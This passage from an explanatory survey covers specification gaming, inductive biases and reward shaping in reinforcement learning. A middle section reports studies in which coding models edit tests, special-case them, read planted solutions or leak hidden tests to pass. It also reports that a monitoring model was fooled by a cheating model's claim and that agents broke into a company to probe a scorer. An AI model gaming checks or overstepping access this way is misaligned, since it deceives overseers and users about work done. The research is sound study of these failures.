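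A more promising test is to make the specification more complete and see which solution still satisfies it. If the designer requires the brick to be upright, the flip no longer earns the reward, whereas it is hard to think of a condition on winning at Go that would rule out Move 37. The test separates the two only because the designer's intention determines which conditions to add. A designer who needed to clean the underside of the brick would be happy with the flip, and one who wanted a program to teach beginners the usual moves of strong players would have to count Move 37 as a mistake, even though it helped to win the game.

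So the difference depends on whether the behaviour is what somebody wanted. That doesn't make it arbitrary, since almost everyone would agree that a flipped brick isn't stacked, and the designer can settle most cases by looking at the behaviour. Go is unusual because its rules define winning completely and AlphaGo's designers wanted a program that wins. Most tasks have no complete definition of success, and designers sometimes don't know whether to welcome an unexpected solution.

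### Do stronger learners game more?

Krakovna and colleagues warned that a very good algorithm might find an intricate loophole that a poorer one would miss. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) was an early systematic test of this idea. It used four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, giving insulin to a patient with diabetes, and playing an Atari game. Pan and colleagues wrote nine *proxy rewards* for these tasks, each a faulty stand-in for a *true reward* that they also wrote. They trained systems on the proxy rewards and measured how well those systems did on the true rewards. They mainly varied the size of the neural network, by a factor of between 100 and 10,000.

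With five of the nine proxies, larger networks were misaligned: they earned more proxy reward but less true reward. In four of these cases, the true reward fell suddenly because networks above a certain size switched to a different kind of behaviour.

In one traffic task, a learned policy controls a car joining a busy highway. The true reward is higher for shorter journeys, and the proxy is higher when the average speed is higher. Smaller networks let the car merge, which slows the others slightly, while larger networks stop it on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars are travelling on the highway at 100 km/h, and merging would bring all 21 cars to 90. Stopping the car on the ramp gives an average of about 95 km/h, so it scores better than merging on the proxy, even though the car's passengers never arrive.

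The type of mistake in the proxy seems to have mattered. Four proxies measured the right things but weighted them wrongly, and only one of these led to misaligned behaviour. The other five measured something different from the true reward or covered only part of the road network, and four of these led to misaligned behaviour. These are small numbers, and the results also depended on what the researchers varied. One Atari proxy did not lead to misaligned behaviour as the neural network grew, but training on it for longer eventually lowered the true reward.

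Designers would have had little warning that a system was gaming the proxy, because in most cases the proxy and the true reward still rose and fell together from one run to the next. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing them with a trusted one, but each of their detectors did little better than chance on at least one task.

Two of the five cases are less clear than the car on the ramp. In the pandemic task, the larger network introduced restrictions earlier, which kept both hospital use and the average level of restrictions low. This counts as misaligned because the true reward, unlike the proxy, penalised the political harm of imposing restrictions before people could see a reason for them. In the diabetes task, the larger network lowered the patient's health risk but used more insulin, which is worse for a patient who has to keep costs down. Another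 designer might have called either result an improvement, as people did with Move 37.

### How often coding models exploit their tests

These systems were small networks trained from scratch on a single task. Researchers now mostly study gaming in language models that write software. Developers use test suites both to train these models and to evaluate them. An ordinary test suite can't measure how often a model games it, because a cheating program and a correct one both pass.

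*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) detects when models violate written instructions by making the tests contradict them. If a function should return 2 for a certain input, the altered test might expect 3. A program that follows the instructions fails, so any program that passes must have violated them. The instructions told the models to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, and not to change the tests. On a set of 349 realistic repair tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of those with one altered test value and 54% of those with two contradictory tests. On harder but self-contained puzzles with one altered value, it passed only 2.9%.

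Some models passed by editing the tests despite the instruction not to, and others by writing code that recognised a particular test and returned the expected answer. To pass a test that required one value to equal two different strings, GPT-5 once created a value that counted as equal to any text compared with it. Zhong and colleagues had other language models look for cheating. These caught 86–89% of cases in the puzzles but only 42–65% in the repair tasks. In one case, the monitoring model accepted the cheating model's claim that its change kept the software compatible with older versions.

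In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) left the official solution and the tests for 89 programming tasks in a folder where the model could find them, and recorded every time it opened one of the files. They also varied what the instructions said about the files. The table gives the share of runs in which each model opened at least one file.

| Model | No warning | Vague warning of a vulnerability | Warning of an information leak | Told not to open solutions or tests | Told not to read the folder |
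|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The first column is hard to interpret. Roth and colleagues say a note in the folder indicated that the model shouldn't explore it, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. A model that read them may not have broken any instruction. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report, and offered to redo the task without them. The other columns are better evidence of gaming, and they may understate it because the monitoring didn't detect other ways of cheating.

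Such tests don't seem to all measure a single tendency to cheat. Roth and colleagues also ran four of the models on two older tests of reward hacking. All four cheated on 78–100% of tasks in ImpossibleBench but on at most 2% in EvilGenie. GLM-5.2 opened the planted files more often than the other three but cheated least on ImpossibleBench. The rate at which a model games its specification is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what opportunity and instructions it had.

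Studies also disagree on whether stronger models game more. Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite in *SpecBench*. They gave models a written description of a large program, such as a database, along with tests of its individual features, and withheld tests that used the features together. Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but weaker models did worse on the hidden ones. The gap between the two scores tended to grow with the size of the program, and even the strongest models had one.

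Zhao and colleagues treat this whole gap as reward hacking. Some of it clearly was, as when a 2,900-line "compiler" stored the answers to the visible tests. But a model that tries to build the database properly can also fail the hidden tests by making mistakes, and weaker models make more of them. The result is good evidence that a bad program can pass the visible tests, but weaker evidence that more capable models are less inclined to cheat.

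Gaming has also made it harder to measure what models can do. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. METR's usual method counts cheating attempts as failures, which gives a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours. Discarding them gives 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400. METR doesn't consider any of these figures robust.

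The first two figures correspond to the two views of specification gaming. A model's exploits count as successes if you only want to know how often it can reach a passing score, but as failures if you want the task done. In most evaluations, this choice changes the result slightly, but here the two results differ by a factor of more than 20.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a security evaluation broke into the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concluded that the agents seemed to have done so mainly to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked.

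### Knowing what was meant and acting on it

The robot arm had no concept of stacking, so it could only follow its reward. A language model is trained on many descriptions of what people want when they ask for a working program, and it can usually explain why a test is wrong. So one might expect gaming to disappear as models get better at understanding instructions and reach the level of a human colleague.

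There is good evidence that models can understand what was intended. Zhong and colleagues gave GPT-5 the same puzzles with contradictory tests under differently worded instructions. The loosest wording asked it to follow the specification and also pass all the tests, so GPT-5 could reasonably have been unsure what they wanted. A second version dropped the request to pass the tests, and GPT-5 still cheated in more than 85% of cases. The strictest version told it to stop and explain if it found a faulty test, and cheating fell from as high as 92% to 1%. The puzzles hadn't changed, so GPT-5 must have been able to recognise the contradictions under every wording. The models in Roth and colleagues' study sometimes discussed the intention openly. GPT-5.6 Sol decided without being asked that it would not use leaked answers, while Gemini 3.1 Pro considered whether running the official solution would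 be an exploit and concluded that it was legitimate problem-solving.

But a system can know what someone wants and still not do it. Kenton and colleagues distinguish a system that is trying to do what a person wants from one that is optimising a defined objective. The second system does what its objective rewards, even if the objective is wrong. They also note that nobody knows how to define "trying" mathematically, and that asking the system what it is trying to do isn't enough, because its answer may be false.

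Reinforcement learning on tests can favour gaming even in a model that understands the intention perfectly. Suppose an honest model passes a share $s$ of its training tasks. A second model is just as capable and makes the same honest attempts, but when it gets stuck it looks for a flaw in the tests. If it can exploit a flaw in a share $q$ of the tasks it would otherwise fail, it passes

$$s + (1 - s)\,q$$

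of them, which is $(1-s)q$ more than the honest model. With $s = 0.5$ and $q = 0.04$, the advantage is two percentage points. Unless the developers detect and penalise the exploits, training rewards them exactly as it rewards correct solutions. Understanding the task doesn't remove this advantage, and understanding how the tests work may increase $q$.

The advantage would disappear if the model could solve every training task honestly. But Gui explains in *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) that a model learns little from tasks it always solves, so builders of training tasks look for ones it sometimes fails. The formula also suggests that models should learn to cheat mainly when they are stuck, and Gui found this pattern. Nearly every model tested searched the environment for answers even though it contained none, usually after an honest attempt had stalled and mostly on the hardest tasks. Roth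 and colleagues also found more cheating on harder tasks. Zhong and colleagues found the reverse, but no honest attempt could succeed in their study, so the model got stuck even on easy tasks.

Gui thinks models learned this behaviour in training environments that leaked the answers. This is plausible, but Gui observed finished models and didn't train any to test it. *Gaia2* provides more direct evidence because its agent learned to exploit the judge during reinforcement learning, although only in one kind of task.

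The objection is still partly right, because a designer can give a language model instructions that it understands, which was impossible with the robot arm, and these instructions often reduce cheating. When Zhong and colleagues let GPT-5 flag a faulty task for a human, its cheating on repair tasks with contradictory tests fell from 54% to 9%, although the same option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1. In Roth and colleagues' experiment, naming the forbidden files nearly eliminated cheating in four of the five models.

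But the designer had to know about those files to name them. Roth and colleagues consider the vague warning the most realistic condition, since in practice a designer can ask a model not to cheat but doesn't know which exploits are available. With that warning, the same four models still opened the files in 12–25% of runs. Even a specific instruction can leave something out. In one run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents. It had already run the solution and test files there, and it reasoned that this might be acceptable because the instruction only prohibited reading.

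## How does a human heuristic restrict what a learner can find?

A heuristic narrows a learner's search to what people expect to work. This usually makes learning faster, but it can keep the learner from finding the best solution if nobody expected it. Specification gaming has the opposite cause, a specification that leaves too much open. Heuristics are a human-supplied form of *inductive bias*, the machine-learning term for anything that makes a learner favour some solutions over others before it has seen evidence for them.

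### Where heuristics enter

Researchers have long used Atari video games to test reinforcement learning, and some of the heuristics used in that work are well studied. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hessel, van Hasselt and colleagues, 2019) examines several that people often considered essential for good results. Some change the objective, and others change what the agent observes or can do. Designers can also influence a learner through the examples they give it and the order in which it tries things.

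| Where | Heuristic | What the learner could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | Count every reward above 1 as 1 | A rare reward worth hundreds of points |
| Inputs | Shrink the 210 × 160 colour screen to 84 × 84 in grey | A difference between two objects that shows only in their colour |
| Actions | Repeat every chosen action 4 times | A move that needs exact timing |
| Examples | Begin by imitating human players | A strategy that people don't use |
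| Order of search | Explore near visible objects first | A reward in a place that looks empty |

Suppose the best policy for a task is $\pi^*$. A heuristic can make $\pi^*$ *unreachable* by removing it from the set of policies that the learner searches. For example, an agent that sees only shades of grey can't learn a policy that treats a red object differently from a green one of the same brightness. A heuristic can also leave $\pi^*$ in the set but *rank it below a worse policy*, as a cap on rewards may do. Or it can leave $\pi^*$ reachable and with the highest score, but *untried* because the learner spends its time on other policies.

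These problems need different remedies. With more training, a learner may eventually find a policy it hasn't tried, but it will never find one it can't reach. If the objective ranks a worse policy first, more training or a stronger learner can make the result worse, as with some of Pan and colleagues' proxy rewards.

### Repeating actions around a ring

Hessel and colleagues used a tiny environment to study the effect of repeating actions. It has 11 states in a ring, which can be numbered 0 to 10, and the agent starts in state 0. One action moves it forward one state and the other leaves it where it is. Staying in state 10 ends the episode and gives a reward of 100, which is the only reward in the environment.

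An agent that chooses a new action at every step can move forward 10 times and then stay put. Now suppose the designer makes it repeat every action 4 times. After $k$ decisions to move forward, the agent is in state $4k \bmod 11$, the remainder when $4k$ is divided by 11. It therefore stops in these states:

$$4,\ 8,\ 1,\ 5,\ 9,\ 2,\ 6,\ 10.$$

It passes over state 10 twice and first stops there after 8 decisions, or 32 steps. The 10-step route is no longer possible, and this 32-step route is the best one left. Counting the step that collects the reward, the highest possible average falls from about 9.1 points per step to about 3.0.

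The experiment's results depended heavily on how many times the agent repeated each action. Repeating each action 5 times would take it to state 10 in two decisions, with no detour. Hessel and colleagues also trained an agent that learned how many times to repeat each action, up to 10. It soon found a suitable number and did very well.

A 12-state ring, which is not in the paper, shows a more serious failure. If the reward is in state 11, the last one, an agent that repeats every action 4 times can only stop in states 4, 8 and 0. It never reaches the reward, however long it trains and however large the reward is. In general, an agent that repeats each action $c$ times on a ring of $n$ states can stop in the last one only if $c$ and $n$ have no common factor above 1. A designer who looked only at the score would see zero throughout and might conclude that the task was too hard for the learner.

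Repeating actions still has advantages. It saves computation because the agent makes fewer decisions. It also makes the difference between a good action and a bad one easier to measure, since a single step rarely changes much. An agent that repeats each random action also gets further from where it started than one that picks a new action at every step, which tends to jitter back and forth. Repetition therefore removes some policies from the search but makes the learner more likely to try others.

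### Capping and discounting rewards

Atari games award very different numbers of points. In many learning algorithms, larger rewards cause larger changes to the network's weights, so settings that suit a game with single points may fail in a game with thousands. A common solution is *reward clipping*, which replaces each reward $r$ with

$$\tilde{r} = \max(-1, \min(1, r)).$$

Suppose an agent has time either to hit 20 small targets worth 1 point each or to reach one well-guarded target worth 500. The true scores are 20 and 500, but after clipping they are 20 and 1, so the agent learns to hit the small targets. Clipping also hides large losses. A policy that hits two small targets and then crashes, losing 500 points, has a true score of −498 but a clipped score of +1. In a game where every reward is above 1, an agent trained on clipped rewards tries to score as often as possible, however many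 points each score is worth.

Hessel and colleagues compared clipping with PopArt, a method that rescales returns instead. It keeps track of their mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network learns a normalised estimate $n(s)$ of the return from each state $s$. The ordinary estimate is then

$$v(s) = \mu + \sigma\, n(s).$$

Since $\sigma$ is positive, a state with a higher normalised estimate also has a higher unnormalised one. PopArt can therefore keep the updates to a manageable size without changing which policy is best.

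The discount factor can also rank policies wrongly. People judge an Atari agent by its total score, but they usually train it to value later points less. With a discount factor of 0.99, 100 points received 500 steps from now count for about 0.66, less than one point now. An agent trained this way may learn to ignore a large reward that takes a long time to reach.

### What happened on Atari and on new tasks

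To see how much these heuristics mattered, Hessel and colleagues replaced each one with a learned or adaptive method and trained the resulting agent on 57 Atari games. They then changed one part at a time, either restoring the usual heuristic or using neither the heuristic nor its replacement.

| Heuristic | Replacement | Replacement compared with heuristic | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat each action 4 times | Learn how often to repeat, up to 6 times | Almost as good | Stopped improving earlier |
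| A tuned discount factor | Learn the discount factor | Slightly better | Very poor |
| Clip rewards | Rescale returns with PopArt | Clearly worse | Very poor |
| Small grey screen | Learn from the full colour screen, with a network that has memory | Better | Not applicable |

The poor results in the last column are evidence against simply giving a learner the true objective. The agent without discounting trained on the total score, which was what the researchers cared about, so its objective ranked every policy correctly. It still did very badly overall because it failed to find the good policies. An objective that ranks some policies wrongly can therefore lead to a better result if it makes good policies much easier to find.

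Clipping also continued to outperform PopArt, which suggests that it does more than keep the updates manageable. Hessel and colleagues think that seeking frequent rewards is a good strategy in many Atari games. But some games were exceptions to the overall results. In Centipede, the clipped agent got stuck with poor policies and PopArt did much better. In Bowling, the agent without discounting beat some of the strongest Atari agents of the time.

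The researchers then trained the agent with all the replacements and one with all the usual heuristics on 28 simulated control tasks, without further tuning. The agent with the replacements did much better on average. It also beat an agent that another team had tuned for these tasks, although the tuned agent did better on a few of them. This supports the idea that the heuristics suited Atari in particular.

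The experiment can't show which heuristic was responsible, because it replaced all of them together. Clipping can't have caused any policies to be ranked wrongly, since every reward in the control tasks already lies between 0 and 1. The results are from 2019, and newer learners may depend less on these heuristics.

### People playing a game with hidden rewards

Human players also bring expectations to a game. For *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues designed a simple game with a robot and a princess, and hid rewards in parts of the screen that looked empty. The 30 people who played it assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that chose its moves at random collected almost four times as much reward.

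The players didn't try the better solution here, although they were free to explore the empty space and the rewards there would have counted. This may be partly because of what they thought they were supposed to do. In their main experiments, Dubey and colleagues told people to finish as quickly as possible and paid them for finishing. If the researchers did the same here, ignoring the empty space was a sensible way to follow the instructions.

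The rest of the study shows that the same expectations are usually useful. In another game, the player had to fetch a key and take it to a door while avoiding enemies and spikes. People finished it in 1.8 minutes on average. In a second version, the researchers kept the rules and the shortest route the same but changed the graphics so that nobody could recognise objects, ladders or platforms. The average time rose to 20 minutes, and the average number of deaths rose from about 3 to 40.

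In a smaller game, people needed about 3,000 key presses to finish, while a learner designed to seek out unfamiliar situations needed about 4 million. Two methods without that preference, a standard learner and a systematic search, were still far from finishing after 10 million steps. Random play won in the princess game only because the rewards were where people didn't think to look and were easy to reach by accident.

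### Why no learner is free of bias

Results from Dubey and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning agents start with some prior knowledge, although the researchers describe them as having none. Their agent took nearly twice as long when the platforms and ladders no longer looked alike. They attribute this to its convolutional network, which detects the same visual patterns anywhere in an image. This design in effect builds in the assumption that things that look alike behave alike.

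Every learner needs some assumption of this kind. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021) explain why in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, using the example of predicting whether your oatmeal will be tasty. You make one prediction each morning for three days, knowing only whether the oatmeal was tasty on the previous days. There are $2^3 = 8$ possible histories and 128 possible rules for making the predictions.

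Choose any of the rules. On each day, its prediction is either right or wrong, and each sequence of right and wrong predictions belongs to exactly one history. The rule therefore makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Its average error over all the histories is

$$\frac{1 \cdot 0 + 3 \cdot 1 + 3 \cdot 2 + 1 \cdot 3}{8 \cdot 3} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

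This holds for all 128 rules. Predicting that tomorrow will be like today does no better than predicting the opposite, unless some histories are more likely than others. Preferring one rule means assuming something about the histories that can't be learned from the data alone.

A related theorem applies to searching for a good solution. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, explains that if a search method beats random search on some problems, it must lose by the same total amount on others. Its performance in practice depends on how well it fits the problems people use it for. Wolpert, who published the first of these theorems, stresses that they are not a reason to treat all problems as equally likely.

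Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no learner can succeed everywhere using data alone, but they reject the conclusion some people draw from the no-free-lunch theorems, that all learning algorithms are equally good. If every history is equally likely, then after two tasty breakfasts the third is still as likely to be bad as good. Averaging over histories this way therefore assumes that nobody can learn anything. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (2023) adds that real problems share a lot of structure and that the biases of neural networks suit it well. Patternless data is rare in practice, even though almost all possible long sequences of data are patternless.

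So designers can only choose between biases, and a learner can overcome some more easily than others. In the Atari experiments, the agent that learned how often to repeat its actions was biased too, since people had decided that repetition was useful and set the maximum at 6. But it could still learn to repeat every action 4 times if that worked best, or to do something else if it didn't, while the agent with a fixed number of repeats couldn't change that number.

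### Learning rules found by machine

The *learning rule*, which determines how experience changes a network's weights, is largely a product of human judgement. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often borrow such rules from other kinds of machine learning, even though they aren't ideal for reinforcement learning. The earlier *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* treated it as an open question whether a machine could find alternatives to the field's basic concepts, such as estimates of future reward.

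At Google DeepMind, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) let a machine find a learning rule called DiscoRL. They trained many agents at once, each in its own environment, using the same rule, a neural network that started out random. They repeatedly measured how well the agents did and adjusted the rule to improve their performance. The agents also made predictions whose meaning nobody had defined, and some of these turned out to be about events such as large rewards in the near future.

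One version of the rule came from 57 Atari games and a later one from 103 environments. The lab reports that the rule matched or beat leading human-designed rules on several benchmarks, including in environments not used to produce it, and that it improved as the training environments became more numerous and varied. But people still chose those environments, and a rule may work less well on tasks that differ from them in some basic way.

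Luo and Li's preprint, *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026), tested DiscoRL, a learning rule that came from agents learning alone, on several agents learning together. The results were mixed. In a short navigation experiment, the team's score rose by about 1.07. But when Luo and Li paired the trained agent with its partner from before training, the score was about 0.12 lower than at the start, so the agent alone had become slightly worse. In a cooking game, agents trained with MAPPO, a human-designed method, scored 18.5 with their usual partners and 3.0 with unfamiliar ones. DiscoRL's agents scored 10.0 with unfamiliar partners.

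Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) tried more deliberately to get away from human designs in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*. They had language models write and revise complete learning rules, and kept the rules that trained agents best on five standard tasks. They prohibited several mechanisms that most human-designed rules use, including updating an estimate of future reward from later estimates. This restriction was also a human choice, but they chose it to rule out familiar solutions so that the search would find others.

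The two best rules had mixed results against four human-designed ones. On a swimming task, one scored 248 points, compared with 95 for the best human-designed rule. On a walking task, the better of the two scored 1,604, compared with 4,595 for the best human-designed rule. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that both rules are new combinations of known mechanisms.

They also added an estimate of future reward back to one of the rules. The rule's best scores fell on all three tasks they tried, but varied less from run to run. The estimate looks like a heuristic that makes learning steadier but rules out some of the best behaviour, and the researchers interpret it that way too. The evidence is limited because the rule had evolved without such an estimate and might simply not have worked well with one. The researchers also recorded the best score at any point in training, which favours rules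 whose performance goes up and down.

Rules that machines discover can also have unhelpful biases. Li, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models*, used a language model to rewrite a method for solving games such as poker. The method plays many rounds against itself and averages its strategies. They measured *exploitability*, the average amount a player could gain by switching to the best possible reply. The new method had the lowest exploitability in 15 of 18 games when compared with leading human-designed methods.

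Its most useful feature left the first 500 of 1,000 rounds out of the average, so poor early play didn't affect the final strategy. Other features helped mainly in the four games that the search had used for scoring. Li and colleagues removed those features and kept a simpler core. The simpler method was typically about six times as exploitable as the original in the four scoring games but about a quarter less exploitable in the others. Many of those other games were larger versions of the scoring games, and all the results came from a single run of the search. Li and colleagues recommend using such searches to propose ideas, then having researchers test which ones work in new games and decide what to keep.

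## When does rewarding intermediate steps change the final behaviour?

*Reward shaping* means adding rewards for intermediate steps so that a learner makes progress sooner, as Popov and colleagues did with their robot arm. These rewards are heuristics inside the objective, and they can change which policy scores best. One kind of added reward never changes the best policy, even if the designer is wrong about how to do the task.

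Designers use shaping because a learner may never earn a reward that comes only at the end. Imagine a maze with 20 junctions in a row, each with three exits, where a wrong exit ends the attempt. A learner that chooses at random gets through about once in $3^{20}$ (3.5 billion) attempts. If the designer also rewards every fifth junction, random choices reach the first reward about once in $3^5 = 243$ attempts. Once the learner knows that stretch, it needs about as many more attempts to reach the next reward. Roy (2024), in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, calls this one of the field's central dilemmas, because rewards for the final outcome alone are often natural to specify but difficult to learn from.

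*NFQ2.0* (2025) shows the dilemma on a standard test problem, in which a learner moves a cart to swing up a pole and balance it. Without shaping, the learner needs many episodes to first find the upright position, and it starts to improve only after that. Shaping speeds this up substantially but may affect the quality of the policy in unwanted ways. If the designer mainly wants the pole upright as quickly as possible, the paper recommends a plain cost for time, without shaping. The researchers also tried adding one recorded episode from a working policy to help the learner find the goal under that cost.

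### A bicycle and a boat

The best-known early failure involved a simulated bicycle. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a learner first to balance and then to ride to a goal. A penalty for falling was enough for the balancing task, as Randløv (1998) explains in *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*. In one run, the longest ride in the first 151 attempts was 7 metres. Learners fell about 500 times on average before they could stay up for 1,000 seconds.

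In one bicycle-riding task, the goal was at least a kilometre away, according to *Path Following and Stabilisation of a Bicycle Model* (2024), so a learner that could only just balance had little chance of coming across it. Rewarding the learner for moving towards the goal was meant to help. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) reports that the bicycle instead rode in small circles, earning this reward repeatedly without arriving. Circling gains reward overall whenever riding towards the goal earns more than riding away loses. If each metre closer earns 1 point and each metre further away loses none, a circle 5 metres across earns about 5 points every lap.

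The circling boat mentioned earlier was playing a racing game called CoastRunners. Players score points for hitting targets along the route and earn none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes how the company used this score as the reward, assuming it would reflect the aim of finishing the race. The trained boat found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players.

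Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. This is right if the goal is for the boat to win the race, since hitting targets is only a means to that. But OpenAI's researchers used the score chosen by the game's makers as the whole reward, rather than adding the targets to an existing reward for finishing. This affects which remedy could have worked.

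Shaping often succeeds, too. Forbes and colleagues mention its use in training a very strong system for the video game Dota 2.

### Why circling was the best policy

Suppose a boat earns 10 points for finishing and 1 for each target, and the discount factor is 0.99. If the boat's first move is step 0, a reward at step $k$ counts for $0.99^k$ of its value. A boat that follows the course hits targets at steps 5, 10, 15 and 20 and finishes at step 20, for a return of

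$$0.99^5 + 0.99^{10} + 0.99^{15} + 0.99^{20} + 10 \cdot 0.99^{20} \approx 11.7.$$

If the first target comes back every 5 steps, a boat that circles it forever earns

$$0.99^5 + 0.99^{10} + 0.99^{15} + \cdots = \frac{0.99^5}{1 - 0.99^5} \approx 19.4.$$

Circling is optimal here, and a learner that settles on it has made no mistake.

Whether circling earns more than finishing depends on the points per target and the discount factor, which the designer may have picked casually. If each target pays $c$ points instead of 1, finishing earns about $8.2 + 3.5c$ and circling $19.4c$, so circling earns more only when $c$ is above about 0.52. If targets are worth 1 point but the discount factor is 0.9, finishing earns about 2.5 and circling 1.4. A designer who tested the rewards at 0.9 would see the boat finish, and might then raise the discount factor for a longer course and find the boat circling.

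Even a reward that is the same at every step can change the final behaviour if the task can end. In a task that never ends, adding a constant to every reward raises all returns equally. But if a boat can end its race by finishing, and earns 10 for finishing, nothing for targets, and 0.2 for every step it stays in the race, then finishing at step 20 gives a discounted return of about 12, while staying in the race forever gives 20. The boat therefore does best by never finishing.

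Designers still use such bonuses and balance them by hand, usually through trial and error. *CycleRL* (2026) trains a learner to control a bicycle, giving it a constant reward for every step the bicycle stays upright, plus rewards for keeping to a given speed and direction. It weights the speed and direction rewards more heavily so that the learner doesn't just keep the bicycle upright and still.

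### A bonus that cancels out

In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that designers can avoid this problem by giving the bonus a particular form. The designer first assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which expresses how promising the state seems. Roy compares this to a topographic map whose peaks guide the learner. When the learner moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives the bonus

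$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

on top of the ordinary reward. Moving to a more promising state usually earns a positive bonus, and moving back costs about as much. The theorem is that adding $F$ leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged, whatever numbers the designer chose for $\Phi$.

To prove it, take any run through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_T$ and add up the discounted bonuses:

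$$\big(\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)\big) + \big(\gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \gamma\Phi(s_1)\big) + \cdots + \big(\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \gamma^{T-1}\Phi(s_{T-1})\big).$$

Each bracket begins with a term that the next bracket subtracts again. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. Only two terms remain:

$$\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the first of these is zero, the run's return with the bonus is its original return minus $\Phi(s_0)$. The potential of the starting state doesn't depend on what the learner does, so every policy's expected return from that state falls by the same amount and the ranking of policies doesn't change.

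The proof works only if the leftover term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ disappears. In a task that goes on forever, it shrinks to zero as long as $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. In a task that ends, the designer has to set the potential of every final state to zero. The bonus must also use the same discount factor as the return, or the terms won't cancel. The potential may change over time, as Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012, but in the basic theorem it can't depend on which action the learner takes.

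For the boat, the designer could replace the rewards for targets with a potential of 0 before the first target, 1 after it, 2 after the second, 3 after the third, and 0 at the finish. Passing the first target then earns a bonus of 0.99. Going back to pass it again loses 1, and each step between the first two targets loses 0.01. Over an endless series of circles, the discounted bonuses and losses add up to zero. They also add up to zero for a boat that finishes, because the last move takes away 3 points. Its return is therefore the discounted prize, $10 \cdot 0.99^{20} \approx 8.2$, which is more than it would get by circling.

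Designers can easily overlook the condition on final states. Suppose a designer uses potentials of 10, 20 and 30 and sets the potential at the finish to zero, but forgets that the race also ends if the boat runs aground. A boat that runs aground just as it passes the third target, at step 15, keeps a bonus of $0.99^{16} \cdot 30 \approx 25.5$, about three times the value of finishing. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Müller and Kudenko, 2025) points out that the condition also applies when the designer stops an episode after a fixed number of steps.

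Applying the theorem would not have stopped the circling at OpenAI. The theorem guarantees only that the best policy under the original reward stays the best, and under the game's score that policy may well have been circling. OpenAI would first have needed to reward finishing the race. It could then have used rewards for hitting the targets to guide learning without changing which policy was best.

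### Is any other bonus safe?

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse. As Müller and Kudenko state it, a designer who assumes nothing about how the environment works or what it rewards can guarantee an unchanged optimal policy only with a bonus equivalent to the potential-based form. Any other bonus changes the best policy in at least one task, but it may be harmless in the task at hand. For example, the boat's bonus of 0.1 per target isn't potential-based, but finishing is still optimal.

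Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give the intuition for the case without discounting. If the bonuses around some loop add up to more than zero, the learner can go round it forever, so safe bonuses must add up to zero around every loop. Such bonuses are differences in potential, like changes in height on a hillside, which add up to zero when you walk in a circle.

A designer who knows more about the task can make other bonuses safe. *ELLA* (2021) rewards a learner for completing simple instructions on the way to a more complex one. If the learner succeeds at the complex task, a final deduction cancels all its bonuses, so success is worth the same as before. A learner that fails keeps its bonuses, because deducting those too would make them much less helpful. The designer prevents deliberate failure by keeping the bonuses small enough that no failed attempt can earn more than the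 best policy. In the boat example, this would mean a bonus of at most about 0.42 per target, since circling would then earn less than 8.2. But to calculate this limit, the designer needs to know roughly what success is worth and how many bonuses a failing learner could collect. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) describes, for each task, the full set of changes to a reward that preserve the task's optimal policies.

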